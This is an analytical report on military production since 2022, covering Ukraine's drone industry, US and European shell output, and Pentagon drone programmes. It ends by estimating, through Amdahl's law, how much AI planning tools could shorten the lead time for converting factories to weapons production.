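Zelensky's figure of 10 million drones is the hardest to interpret. In June it was a forecast for the end of the year (Kostenko (2026), *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість*). A month later Zelensky spoke as though Ukraine had already reached that rate and would double it with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko (2026), *Zelensky Says Ukraine Plans to Double Drone Production to 20M Per Year*). TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026*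 (2026) describes the same figure as capacity.

The November figure is Firsov's estimate, not an official one. RBC-Ukraine's headline, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, refers to drones already made, but in the interview he was estimating how many Ukraine would make by the end of the year. If he is right, adding the other types of drone would bring the total to around Zelensky's 10 million. Metz's estimate, in Stone's (2026) *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output*, implies a total closer to Boev's plan.

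Procurement data from October do not settle the question. The headline of Powers (2026), *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, is wrong on two counts. The ministry was describing deliveries to its procurement agency, not production, and an increase to 3.7 times the earlier level is a rise of 270 per cent, not 370. According to RBC-Ukraine, the 3.7-fold increase is for FPV drones, and the agency had already ordered 54 per cent more of them than in all of 2025.

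The agency received 2.4 million FPVs in 2025. If it ordered about the same number that year, its 2026 orders would have reached about 3.7 million by October. But if deliveries arrived evenly through 2025 and then rose 3.7-fold, it would have received nearly 7 million by then. Neither assumption is reliable, because orders can carry over into the next year and deliveries were rising during 2025.

Most of this evidence is consistent with a total of 6 to 10 million drones of all kinds in 2026, which would be 1.5 to 2.5 times the 2025 total.

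### Why the army received fewer drones than factories could make

In December 2025 the defence minister said the army would receive 3 million FPV drones that year, nearly 2.5 times as many as in 2024 (Zadorozhnyy (2025), in *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones*). A month later the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) put capacity at more than 8 million FPVs a year. Part of the gap between deliveries and capacity exists because capacity grew during 2025 and the January figure describes the end of that growth, and most of the rest is due to limited funding.

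A similar gap had existed for at least two years. By 2024 the industry's capacity had grown within a year from 300,000 drones to 4 million, but the state paid for only about a million in the first half of 2024, according to Odessa Journal's *Investments in Ukrainian defense-tech startups could reach $50 million in 2024* (2024). Output that year was 2.2 million, or 55 per cent of capacity. In June 2025 Zelensky said that Ukraine could make more than 8 million drones a year if it had the funds (Euromaidan Press' *Zelenskyy*), but it made about half that number.

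Ukraine's procurement agency signed drone contracts worth about $8 billion in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026). Eight million FPV drones at $400 each would cost $3.2 billion, less than half of that, but the agency also had to buy long-range drones, interceptors, bomber drones and reconnaissance aircraft with the same money. In 2024 the government ordered 1.6 million drones for 114 billion hryvnias, an average of about $1,800 each, according to OSW's figures.

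Foreign money helps, though it can arrive late. In October 2026 Ukraine had not yet used €15.4 billion of the EU defence support available to it by the end of the year, according to Powers. Manufacturers need to know about orders well in advance because they have to buy parts first. That June a deputy defence minister told NATO parliamentarians that Ukraine could eventually make 20 million drones a year. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils ambitious plan to produce 20 million drones annually* (2026) names funding as the main constraint. Officials asking for aid have a reason to give high estimates of capacity, and nobody has tested whether the industry could find enough motors and batteries for that many drones.

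### Growth through small firms

Ukraine could make FPV drones without a factory like Alabuga because a person with a soldering iron can assemble one at a table. An FPV is a small frame with four motors, a battery, a camera, a radio and a circuit board that controls flight. Michigan Public's *Ukraine is amping up drone production to get an edge* (2024) describes a software developer in Kyiv who built them in his kitchen after work. At Klyn, a workshop that a former florist opened, about ten volunteers come regularly and three engineers work full time (Inkstick's *From florist to drone maker*).

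Volunteers mattered most at the start, when the state bought few drones and donors paid for many of those at the front. Zarembo and Csernatoni (2024), in *Civil Society as Arms Producer*, treat this as civil society taking over a task that normally belongs to the state. But companies, not volunteers working at home, made most of Ukraine's millions of drones, and Just Security reports that private firms produce about 90 per cent of FPVs.

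The number of companies grew almost as suddenly as output. Snake Island Institute estimates that Ukraine had 7 drone makers in 2022, 87 in 2023 and more than 500 in 2024. OSW counts 41 newly registered aircraft companies in 2022, 132 in 2023 and 183 in 2024, too few to account for 500 drone makers. The larger figure may include informal workshops or companies that already existed. Only about 160 firms make FPVs.

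Production is also unevenly spread among the companies. Just Security counts 40 to 50 market leaders, and Koziuk and Sologoub report that some manufacturers can each make about 1.5 million drones a year. One such company would have almost a fifth of the FPV capacity the government claimed in January 2026.

Friends who had worked in construction, game design and architecture started Fire Point after the 2022 invasion. By August 2025 the company was making about 100 of its FP-1 long-range attack drones a day, at roughly $55,000 each, according to an Associated Press report that month. That is about 3,000 a month, slightly more than the monthly output of 2,700 Geran-2s that HUR thought Russia could reach in September. The FP-1 production figure comes from Fire Point, which was trying to win orders. A year's production at that rate would cost about $2 billion, so growth on this scale depended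 on the state as a customer.

Ukraine's manufacturers together were making about 300 long-range drones a day in August 2026, and the government wanted 1,000 (Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026)).

Imported parts let assemblers expand without first building factories for motors or electronics. Customs officers recorded $7.7 million of drone component imports in 2022, $17.6 million in 2023 and $135.5 million in 2024, according to the Snake Island Institute. These figures must be far too low, because the 2023 imports spread over 800,000 drones come to $22 each, which would not buy the parts for even a basic FPV. Many parts probably arrived by post or under other customs headings.

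### How Ukraine changed its buying rules

In 2023 the Ukrainian government removed value-added tax and customs duties on imported drones and components, and let manufacturers earn up to 25 per cent profit on state drone contracts. The industry had lost more than 2 billion hryvnias in 2022. According to OSW, it made a net profit of 4.6 billion in 2023 and 13.8 billion in 2024.

The government also set up Brave1 in 2023 to bring together inventors, soldiers, officials and investors. Brave1 gives grants, helps companies register new products and connects them with military units that can test them. By the end of the year it had made 135 grants worth $2.3 million, or about $17,000 each. Private investors put about $5 million into Ukrainian defence start-ups in 2023, according to the Kyiv School of Economics (2024). Both sums are small beside the roughly $2.8 billion of drones the government ordered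 in 2024. Brave1 may have helped good designs reach the front sooner, but government orders paid for mass production.

Military units could also buy drones themselves. During 2023, cities could pass on 10 to 100 per cent of the income tax they collected to the units registered there, and brigades spent some of it on drones. This let manufacturers deal with the people who flew their drones. The government ended this arrangement around the start of 2024 and moved the tax revenue to the central budget.

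Central purchasing also caused problems. New rules in December 2024 required suppliers to certify their drones, because units were using hundreds of models of uneven quality. OSW reports that the paperwork slowed deliveries and gave officials new opportunities for corruption. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency also warned that officials could favour a supplier by requesting its product by name (NACP's *Ministry of Defense implements new approach to UAV procurement following NAPC recommendations*).

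In the summer of 2025 the defence ministry opened DOT-Chain Defence, an online marketplace where units choose equipment and pay for it from the state budget. The procurement agency signs the contracts, pays the suppliers and arranges transport. The marketplace delivered about 200,000 FPV drones in its first five months and, according to Ukrinform, more than a million drones and other items between January and mid-September 2026. By October more than 500 units were using it, and it supplied a fifth of the drones the agency bought (Mukhina (2026), in *Fifteen months ago, Ukraine's online arms store for front-line units didn't exist*). In November, items in stock took about eight days to arrive (Mukhina (2026), in *What do front-line units pick most from Ukraine’s unique 1,800-item weapons store?*).

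The agency still buys most drones directly, but since March 2026 officials have ranked models by their results in combat, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026). The General Staff uses the ranking and requests from units to decide which models to buy and how many, and the agency signs the contracts. A company whose drones stop hitting their targets should therefore lose orders, though its competitors still need time to expand.

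### How fast new types reached the front

Contact with soldiers shortened the design cycle. Just Security reports that engineers get performance data from combat units and send back modified drones within weeks.

Fibre-optic drones are a good example because both the delay and the ramp-up in production are documented. They trail a thin glass cable that carries the pilot's commands and the video, so an enemy cannot jam the signal. Ukrainian forces had early models in 2023, but developers dropped the idea in favour of drones that use AI to follow a target. Russia began using its own fibre-optic drones in combat in the summer of 2024 and used them in large numbers from early 2025.

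Ukraine tested new models of fiber-optic drone in March 2025 and delivered the first in April. The army received 374,000 that year, and in 2026 it had already received more than 92 per cent of that number by late April, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). Deliveries had reached a rate of more than a million a year about 12 months after they began. This growth was very fast, but Ukraine had earlier lost more than a year by choosing the wrong technology.

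Interceptor drones, which chase and ram Gerans, also went into mass production quickly. Ukraine made 100,000 in 2025 (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Ukrainian Defense Industry* (2026)). By December the army was receiving nearly 950 a day (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Nearly 950 anti-Shahed interceptor drones per day*), more than three times the year's average daily output.

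### Parts, jamming and pilots

Ukraine assembles most of its drones but does not make many of their most important parts. Ukrainian manufacturers supply only about a quarter of the flight controllers for domestic FPVs and 14 per cent of the motors and thermal cameras, according to Euromaidan Press.

China has tightened its export rules several times since 2023, and in September 2024 it restricted motors, cameras, radios and flight controllers. Some parts tripled in price. China's recorded share of Ukraine's component imports fell from nearly 90 per cent at the start of 2024 to about 38 per cent in the first half of 2025. The real decline may be smaller, because Chinese goods also reach Ukraine through countries such as Poland. Of the 30 Ukrainian manufacturers that Snake Island Institute surveyed, 29 still imported parts from China.

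Russia competes with Ukraine for suppliers. Oleksandr Yakovenko, the founder of TAF Drones, was negotiating to buy the whole output of a Chinese motor factory, but Russian buyers then bought the factory. It made about 100,000 motors a month, enough for 25,000 four-motor drones.

Ukraine's tax rules made it harder to replace these imports. A company could import a finished motor without paying value-added tax, but it had to pay the tax on magnets for making one.

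Jamming also makes drones obsolete quickly. OSW cites estimates that jamming stopped up to 75 per cent of the drones both sides used in 2024, and that 60 to 80 per cent of FPV strikes fail to destroy their targets. Just Security reports that units sometimes wait months for equipment that is out of date when it arrives, and that some brigades rework up to half of their drones before using them. Delivery figures therefore overstate the number of usable weapons, as they did for American bombers.

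Small workshops are harder for Russia to find and bomb than one large factory. But dispersing production makes quality inconsistent and leads to a huge variety of parts. Ukraine's drone forces fly more than 250 models. Ukrainian companies lack the distance that protects Alabuga, and some have set up joint ventures in Germany, Britain and elsewhere, partly to produce in safer places.

Ukraine is also short of skilled people. More than 120,000 IT and engineering professionals have left since 2022, according to Just Security, and one large defence company in Kyiv has over 700 technical vacancies. At the front, every ordinary FPV needs a trained pilot for its whole flight, and flying 8 million a year would mean about 22,000 flights a day. Ukrainian developers are working on software that steers a drone over the last few hundred metres, where jamming is worst, but according to OSW, a human operator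 still decides whether to strike. An AI-directed force would need fewer pilots, so Ukraine's FPV output is weak evidence of how many drones such a force could use without them.

### Three million drones and three hundred bombers

Ukraine's army received about 3 million FPV drones in 2025, while American factories built about 96,000 military aircraft in 1944. These numbers can't be meaningfully compared directly because the aircraft were far more expensive. Just Security gives the price of an FPV as $300 to $400, though better ones cost more. For example, the government's fundraising platform paid 24,500 hryvnias, or about $550, for each drone in a batch it bought in July 2026 (UNITED24 (2026)). The Army Air Forces paid an average of about $215,000 for a B-24 in 1944, roughly $4 million in today's money.

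At $400 each, 10,000 FPVs cost as much as one B-24, and Ukraine's 3 million cost as much as 300 B-24s. In August 1944, Willow Run built 300 bombers in about three weeks. If each FPV weighs 2 kilograms without its explosive charge, 3 million weigh 6,000 tonnes, about as much as 360 empty B-24s.

Price and weight measure manufacturing effort but not military value. In June 2025 Ukraine used 117 FPVs to attack Russian bomber bases in Operation Spiderweb. *Drones, Robots and the New Cost of War* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that the drones cost up to $1,000 each and that Ukraine said they damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft. The drones could reach the airfields only because Ukrainian agents had first brought them close by lorry. A B-24 could carry more than two tonnes of bombs over a thousand kilometres and return for another load, whereas most FPVs fly a few kilometres and can be used only once.

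## Shell and drone production in the United States and Europe since 2022

Since 2022, the United States and its European allies have tried to raise arms output mainly by placing contracts, without making companies give up civilian work. American artillery shell output grew about two and a half times in four years, far less than planned. By late August 2026, the Pentagon's main programme for small attack drones had received about 13,000 drones. Ukraine expanded its drone industry under invasion, and one company there reportedly makes about that many in three or four days.

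### American artillery shells

The 155 mm shell is the standard ammunition for Western howitzers. One plant forges and machines the steel body, and another fills it with explosive. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States was making about 14,000 shells a month.

The Pentagon first aimed to produce 85,000 155mm shells a month by 2028, then in September 2023 raised the goal to 100,000 a month in 2025, according to The Western Journal's *U.S. Army Can't Keep Up with Munitions Production*, which cites Defense News. Output doubled in 2023 to more than 28,000 a month, and Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month* quotes the Army's next forecast. The schedule then slipped repeatedly, according to Minadeo (2025) in *Army's 155mm production rate stalls, 100,000 per month mark delayed*.

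| Forecast made | Shells a month | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 100,000 | 2025 | Missed |
| Early 2024 | 70,000–80,000 | End of 2024 | About 40,000 |
| Mid-2024 | 100,000 | December 2025 | Missed |
| July 2025 | 100,000 | Mid-2026 | 36,000 in March 2026 |

From Russia's invasion of Ukraine to the summer of 2024, monthly US output of 155mm shells grew about 50% a year, doubling roughly every 20 months. It then stopped growing for at least a year and a half. The final figure comes from a July 2026 report by the Pentagon's inspector general, which Altman (2026) quotes in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*. It is lower than the 40,000 a month the Army had been announcing since 2024, so either output fell or the Army and the inspector general count differently.

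The inspectors called shell bodies the limiting factor, Army Times (2026) reports. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives the figures for each plant:

| Plant making shell bodies | Planned a month | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | About 10,000 |
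| **Total** | **101,000** | **About 46,000** |

The Scranton plant accounts for more than a third of the shortfall in shell bodies, although Mesquite gets most of the blame. The plants were also making about 10,000 more bodies a month than the Army was finishing as rounds. Some of that gap may be the normal delay between forging shells and filling them, but the Army had also missed its goal for filling capacity.

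The Army ordered the Mesquite plant in November 2022 from General Dynamics, which also runs the two Pennsylvania plants. The company proposed buying machinery designed for an older shell, the M107, and adapting it to the longer and heavier M795. Army officials knew this was risky but accepted it because the machinery was available and they expected adapting it to be quicker than ordering new equipment.

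General Dynamics was missing milestones within seven months. The plant opened in May 2024, and by March 2026, 40 months after the contract, it had not made one shell body that met the specification. The Army had spent $469 million. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that General Dynamics would put in $200 million of its own money and replace the equipment, which came from the Turkish company Repkon. The new plan is for 20,000 bodies a month instead of 30,000. The Army expects to get another 9,000 from other suppliers by December 2028.

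American engine makers had a similar experience in the 1940s. Existing machinery saves time only if it suits the new product, and converting a car engine plant took about as long as building a new one.

Filling capacity has grown more steadily. A plant in Camden, Arkansas, is designed to fill 50,000 shells a month and one in Parsons, Kansas, 12,000. In August 2025 the Army awarded a $635 million contract for a new complex in Iowa, as Chambers (2025) reports in *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*. The Army expects to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, but it can produce that many rounds only if it can get enough shell bodies.

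Explosives and propellants could become the next constraint. An Army official told Janes at the Mesquite opening that starting production of both still took too long (Roaten, *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding*).

### Europe's promised million

In March 2023, European Union governments promised Ukraine a million artillery rounds within 12 months. They delivered about half by the deadline. In November 2024, eight months after the deadline, Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, put the total at just over 980,000. Many of those rounds came from existing stocks, so the delivery figures are a poor measure of factory production.

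European governments were also unwilling to direct industry. The European Commission proposed a power to make companies fill priority ammunition orders first, but governments had it removed before the law passed in July 2023. Borrell said late that year that manufacturers were exporting about 40 per cent of their output to countries other than Ukraine.

The Commission later announced that European capacity had reached a million shells a year in January 2024 and would reach two million by the end of 2025. Grosswald's *European Ammunition and Energetics Capacity* (2026), a website that tracks the industry, reports that deliveries in November 2026 were still well below the announced capacity and that Europe is expanding its forges faster than the chemical plants that supply the explosives. That month the German manufacturer Rheinmetall lowered its sales forecast, partly because it expected customers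 to take longer to accept batches of ammunition.

New entrants also need years to start producing shells. The Polish company WB Group was still testing inert shells in December 2025 and planned to be ready for series production a year later (Link-Lenczowski, *WB Group to start 155 mm shell production in 2026*). Janes reports that a planned Turkish-run plant in Estonia should start production in 2028.

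Denain and Rivière estimate that combined American and European shell output was flat before the invasion of Ukraine and grew by a factor of 1.7 a year after it. American output grew a little more slowly than that even before it stalled, so European output probably grew faster.

Russian ammunition production grew faster than American or European production. Estonian intelligence estimates that Russia made 400,000 shells, mortar rounds and rockets in 2021 and 7 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian shell production reaches 7 million annually, 17 times pre-invasion levels*. On average, output about doubled each year. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service estimates that 3.4 million of the 2025 total were howitzer shells, about eight times the American rate. Russia first restarted idle plants, which the United States largely lacked, and only later invested heavily in new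 ones.

### Replicator

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and uncrewed boats within two years. Officials wanted to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. They moved $300 million from other programmes, obtained another $200 million for 2024 and asked for $500 million for 2025.

The Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of drones by Replicator's deadline, according to a former defence official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025). The exact number is classified (The Washington Times, 2025). Replicator's former director, T. S. Allen, said the goal had been on track when he left a few months earlier (Maher, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, 2025). Supporters argue that Replicator's more important result was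 changing how the Pentagon buys drones.

Steckler (2026) writes in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that Replicator fielded the Switchblade attack drone quickly by Pentagon standards, but that limited testing had left the drone unprepared for the jamming in Ukraine.

### Drone Dominance and the Army's million

The next programme, Drone Dominance, buys simpler weapons, mostly FPV drones. In December 2025 the Pentagon planned to spend $1 billion over two years on about 340,000 drones (Lopez 2025, *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*). It would buy them in four rounds, each after a competition called a Gauntlet, in which soldiers fly the candidates. The first round was to be 30,000 drones at $5,000 each, and the price was to fall to $2,300 by the last round.

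The plan shrank within ten weeks. In February 2026, two Pentagon officials, West and Metz, told the Senate that they intended to buy over 200,000 drones by January 2028 for $1.1 billion (*The American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026). This raised the average budget per drone from about $2,900 to as much as $5,500.

First-round orders were also smaller than planned. In a Pentagon statement in June, Metz said the department had ordered 30,000 drones, but Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the programme's website showed 20,000 that month. By 25 August the website showed 22,320 ordered and 13,440 (60 per cent) delivered, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026).

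Manufacturers were supposed to deliver all their drones within four and a half months, but after more than five, only three of the 11 had finished. Some of the delivered drones were still waiting for inspection. Deliveries averaged fewer than 2,700 drones a month. The Ukrainian company SkyFall makes 123,000 a month, according to its British partner Skycutter in Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026). The two companies redesigned a SkyFall drone without Chinese parts and won the first Gauntlet with it.

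The drones improved quickly. Only 24 per cent of those in the first Gauntlet flew 10 kilometres. In the second, held around August, all 11 models tested for distance flew 15 kilometres. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that the Pentagon now plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. The last Gauntlet should take place about a year after the second. If the largest order follows it as planned, manufacturers will have only a few months to fill that order before January 2028.

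The Army has a more ambitious goal of its own. In November 2025, when it was buying about 50,000 drones a year (Defence Blog's *U.S. Army plans rapid drone buildup*), it said it would field at least a million within two to three years (Military Times (2025)). To buy a million in total over three years, the Army would have to multiply its annual purchases by about 2.3 each year. American aircraft production grew faster than that in 1941 and 1942, so the goal is not absurd.

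The Army started with almost no drone supply chain. Its vice chief of staff had promised that SkyFoundry, a network of Army and private plants, would make 10,000 drones a month by October 2026, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. If each drone has four motors, that requires 40,000 motors a month. The Army opened its first motor plant only on 30 June 2026, according to the Pentagon's contract management agency, DCMA.

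Larger attack drones have reached American forces in modest numbers. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 drone and counter-drone systems to its Middle East command that year (Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026)). More than 24,000 were counter-drone systems, and only about 1,300 were one-way attack drones (Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026)). Ukrainian intelligence estimates that Russia makes that many attack drones in about a week.

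### Car plants

European car companies have talked about making weapons more than they have made them. In January 2026 Renault confirmed that France's procurement agency had asked it to help make drones. French press reports described a long-range model designed by the aerospace company Turgis Gaillard, with production of up to 600 a month at Renault's Le Mans plant. Volkswagen plans to stop making cars at its Osnabrück plant in 2027 and has discussed the site with arms companies. In 2025 Rheinmetall's head called the plant suitable for military work. Because these are plans and negotiations, there is no lead time to measure yet.

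Denain and Rivière estimate that refitting an American car plant takes six to ten months, citing Ford's Louisville plant, which is switching from petrol to electric vehicles. Because Ford will still be making cars there, the switch is closer to Chrysler's change of tank model than to Ford's first bomber. Volkswagen would not have to give up profitable car production to use its Osnabrück plant, which is an advantage over Detroit in 1940.

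### Why output grew slowly

Unreliable funding slowed some weapons more than others. The Pentagon has had to begin 37 of the last 49 financial years on temporary budgets, which restrict new programmes and production increases, according to Congress's audit office, GAO. An analyst told NOTUS that missile contracts were held up in July 2026 because Congress had not provided the money (*Trump Wants to Scale Up Munitions Production*). GAO also found that the Pentagon had no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to what the forces need (Peck 2026, *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*).

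Lack of money does not explain the problems at the Mesquite plant, which was funded from the start, but it matters more for drones. The whole Drone Dominance budget is about $1.1 billion, while Ukraine signed drone contracts worth about $8 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. No manufacturer would build a plant for millions of FPVs to fill an order for 2,000. But most of the companies were late even with these small orders, so low demand can't be the whole explanation.

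Procurement rules are a weaker explanation than their reputation suggests. Major American weapons programmes now take more than 12 years to deliver a first capability, GAO finds, but officials can avoid much of that process when they want to. The small company SpektreWorks won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for LUCAS, an attack drone copied from the Shahed, and American forces were using it in combat less than a year later. The Army also skipped competitive bidding for Mesquite. Staff at the Scranton plant later told inspectors that this had worried them, because General Dynamics was already slow to maintain equipment there. (The Army's contracting office replied that nobody had raised the concern at the time.)

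The problems at Scranton and Mesquite are consistent with a loss of industrial skill, particularly in making and adapting heavy machinery. The Scranton plant still occupies buildings more than a century old and has struggled to upgrade its equipment. General Dynamics had made shell bodies there for 20 years, which did not prepare it to adapt another company's production line. But the same contractor met its target at Wilkes-Barre, so a general loss of shell-making skill does not fully explain the problems. The inspectors' examples of what went wrong at Mesquite are redacted, so it is hard to tell how much was due to lost skill and how much to a bad choice of machine.

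The ban on Chinese parts is probably the main cause of late deliveries of small drones. Inside Unmanned Systems attributes the delays to shortages of permitted motors, batteries, sensors and chips. One manufacturer told Steckler that parts for an American drone cost "literally 100 times" as much. That figure is hard to reconcile with a finished price of $5,000, but it shows the manufacturer's frustration. American labour also costs more. A Ukrainian drone company told Steckler it paid its average worker $500 a month, about a tenth of a comparable American wage.

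The shortage was partly deliberate. American leaders wanted cheap drones quickly, but they accepted delay to get a supply chain that China could not cut off. Pentagon officials expected the first orders to strain American suppliers and hoped the strain would encourage those suppliers to expand. Starting with the second round, they planned to exclude Chinese motors and batteries. The government is also lending $800 million to Performance Drone Works, an Alabama company, to make components.

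Government powers to direct industry could have removed only some of these obstacles. The Defense Production Act already lets the Pentagon have its orders filled first. Stronger powers could have pushed car-parts makers to produce drone motors or kept European shells from going to other buyers, but they would not have made the machines at Mesquite suitable for the M795 shell. Ukraine came to produce millions of drones a year mostly by paying private companies and letting them buy Chinese parts.

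## Whether AI design and planning tools shorten the lead time

Ford lost months at Willow Run because it had to redraw the B-24, and General Dynamics lost years at Mesquite because its machines could not make the right shell. Current AI systems could probably have helped Ford a good deal. They might have helped General Dynamics decide against buying the machines, but they could not have supplied better ones. How much AI shortens a lead time therefore depends on how much of that time goes to working things out rather than to physical work.

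### Thinking and physical work

A company converting a plant to a new weapon has at least nine kinds of task to finish before it reaches planned output:

| Task | What it involves | What mostly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Drawings | Fixing the shape, material and tolerance of every part | Thinking |
| Process planning | Choosing the machines and steps that make each part | Thinking, then trials on the machines |
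| Tool design | Designing jigs, dies and moulds | Thinking, then making and correcting the tools |
| Scheduling | Deciding what happens when, and who gets which parts | Thinking |
| Supplier search | Finding firms that can make parts | Thinking, then negotiation and samples |
| Construction | Putting up or clearing the building | Physical work |
| Machine delivery | Waiting for machine makers to build and ship equipment | Physical work |
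| Training | Teaching workers the new job | Practice |
| Testing | Trying out parts, then whole weapons | Physical work |

Several of these tasks start with mental work and end with physical work. An engineer with good software might design a die in an afternoon, but a toolmaker still has to cut it from steel, press a part with it, measure the part and correct the die. AI can list every maker of small motors within minutes, but those makers may have no spare capacity.

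The share of lead time spent on design and planning also varies. American car engine factories spent most of their conversion waiting for special machinery, so faster design work would have saved them little time. It would have saved British aircraft firms more in 1937, if Ritchie is right that unfinished drawings held them back. The Chelyabinsk tractor works already had a finished design for the T-34 and built its first one about a month after the order, so AI could have sped up very little.

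### How much time a given speed-up saves

Only tasks on the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another, affect the finishing date. Suppose the drawings for a drone take four months while builders spend six months on the factory hall. Finishing the drawings in a week would not open the plant any sooner.

If a project's lead time is T, and AI speeds up a share p of the critical path by a factor of s, the new lead time is

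T′ = T[(1 − p) + p/s]

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it can be accelerated. For a 24-month conversion in which AI does a third of the critical path ten times as fast,

T′ = 24 × (2/3 + 1/30) = 16.8 months

The result depends heavily on p:

| Share of critical path that AI speeds up (p) | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instantly |
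|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.8 months | 21.8 months | 21.6 months |
| 25% | 21.0 | 18.6 | 18.0 |
| 33% | 20.0 | 16.8 | 16.0 |
| 50% | 18.0 | 13.2 | 12.0 |
| 75% | 15.0 | 7.8 | 6.0 |

With p at a third, going from a tenfold speed-up to instant design saves less than a month. Raising p from a third to a half at the same tenfold speed saves 3.6 months. Once AI is reasonably fast, increasing the range of tasks it can do saves much more time than making it faster.

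The formula overstates the saving if faster design work leaves another chain of tasks as the longest, and understates it if better designs also reduce the physical work. Ford apparently never used many of the dies it made for the B-24, so better planning might have spared its toolmakers a lot of work.

### Earlier attempts to speed up design with software

Boeing designed its 777 airliner entirely on computers in the early 1990s, so that engineers could check how parts fitted together before anyone made them. The company aimed to halve the number of changes, errors and reworked parts, and reported exceeding that target. Yet the 777 took about 55 months from launch to first delivery, compared with 49 for the smaller and simpler 767 a decade earlier. It might have taken even longer without the software.

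In 2010 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began Adaptive Vehicle Make, a programme meant to develop complex military systems at least five times faster. Engineers would assemble a design from a library of component models and test it in simulation. Other software would then configure a factory and write the build instructions. DARPA's slides, *Adaptive Vehicle Make (AVM)*, describe a series of prize competitions ending in a complete infantry fighting vehicle.

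A simulation by de Weck (2012) came close to the promised speed-up. In it, a project with 3,000 requirements took 70 months by traditional methods and about 16 by DARPA's, a speed-up of 4.4 times. With data from the Boeing 777's electric power system, the speed-up was 3.8 times. But the simulation assumed that only half of the design was new and that engineers caught 70 per cent of problems early, both of which a real programme would have had to prove. It also covered only product development, which is one part of getting a product into mass production.

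DARPA never ran the full test. After building and testing a power pack from the first competition, it cancelled the other two open competitions and passed the software to industry years earlier than planned. DARPA (2014) presented this as a success but acknowledged that even its best tools were less mature than commercial software. *Systems Engineering and the META Program*, a forum post, infers that the programme ended without producing a vehicle.

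The T-7A, a training jet that Boeing developed with the Swedish company Saab, is a more recent example. Boeing says digital engineering took it from concept to first flight in 36 months and cut assembly hours by 80 per cent. The US Air Force ordered the aircraft in 2018 and expected to have it in service by 2024, but later moved the date to 2027, partly because of problems with the ejection system, flight-control software and the supply of parts. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, called digital engineering over-hyped and put the likely saving in time and cost at about 20 per cent. The formula gives that saving if software makes 22 per cent of the critical path ten times as fast.

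### AI planning in American shipyards

These programmes predate today's AI systems, which can do much more of the work themselves. The largest current trial in military production is ShipOS, software from the data company Palantir that the US Navy is introducing at shipyards and their suppliers. DefenseScoop's *How the new Navy-Palantir ‘ShipOS’ partnership is informed by Project Maven* reports that the deal, announced in December 2025, is worth $448 million.

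According to the Department of War, Navy pilot projects cut the time to plan a submarine schedule at the shipbuilder Electric Boat from 160 hours of manual work to under 10 minutes, and the time to review materials at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard from weeks to less than an hour. The Navy published these figures to promote software it was buying, and each measures a single office task.

The scheduling result is a speed-up of at least 960 times, from 160 hours to ten minutes or less. But 160 hours is four weeks' work for one planner, so a 24-month project would finish only four weeks earlier, even if everyone else had to wait for the schedule. The larger benefit may come later, because a yard that can reschedule in ten minutes can do so every time a part arrives late.

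Savings in the shipyard itself are still mostly hoped for. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Hires Palantir to Reorganize Shipbuilding Supply Chain With AI* reports that the pilots saved hundreds of hours of labour and that the Navy hopes to take months off its delayed submarine programmes. Palantir's pay depends on results such as delivering valves in 10 months instead of 12, according to a news summary, Ground News' *U.S. Navy Hires Palantir to Reorganize Shipbuilding Supply Chain With AI*. That would be a speed-up of 1.2 times, which is probably a better guide to what planning software can do for a physical part. Palantir's defence head, Mike Gallagher, told Breaking Defense (2025) that the company still had to "prove the value" to shipbuilders, who are supposed to take over the cost after two years.

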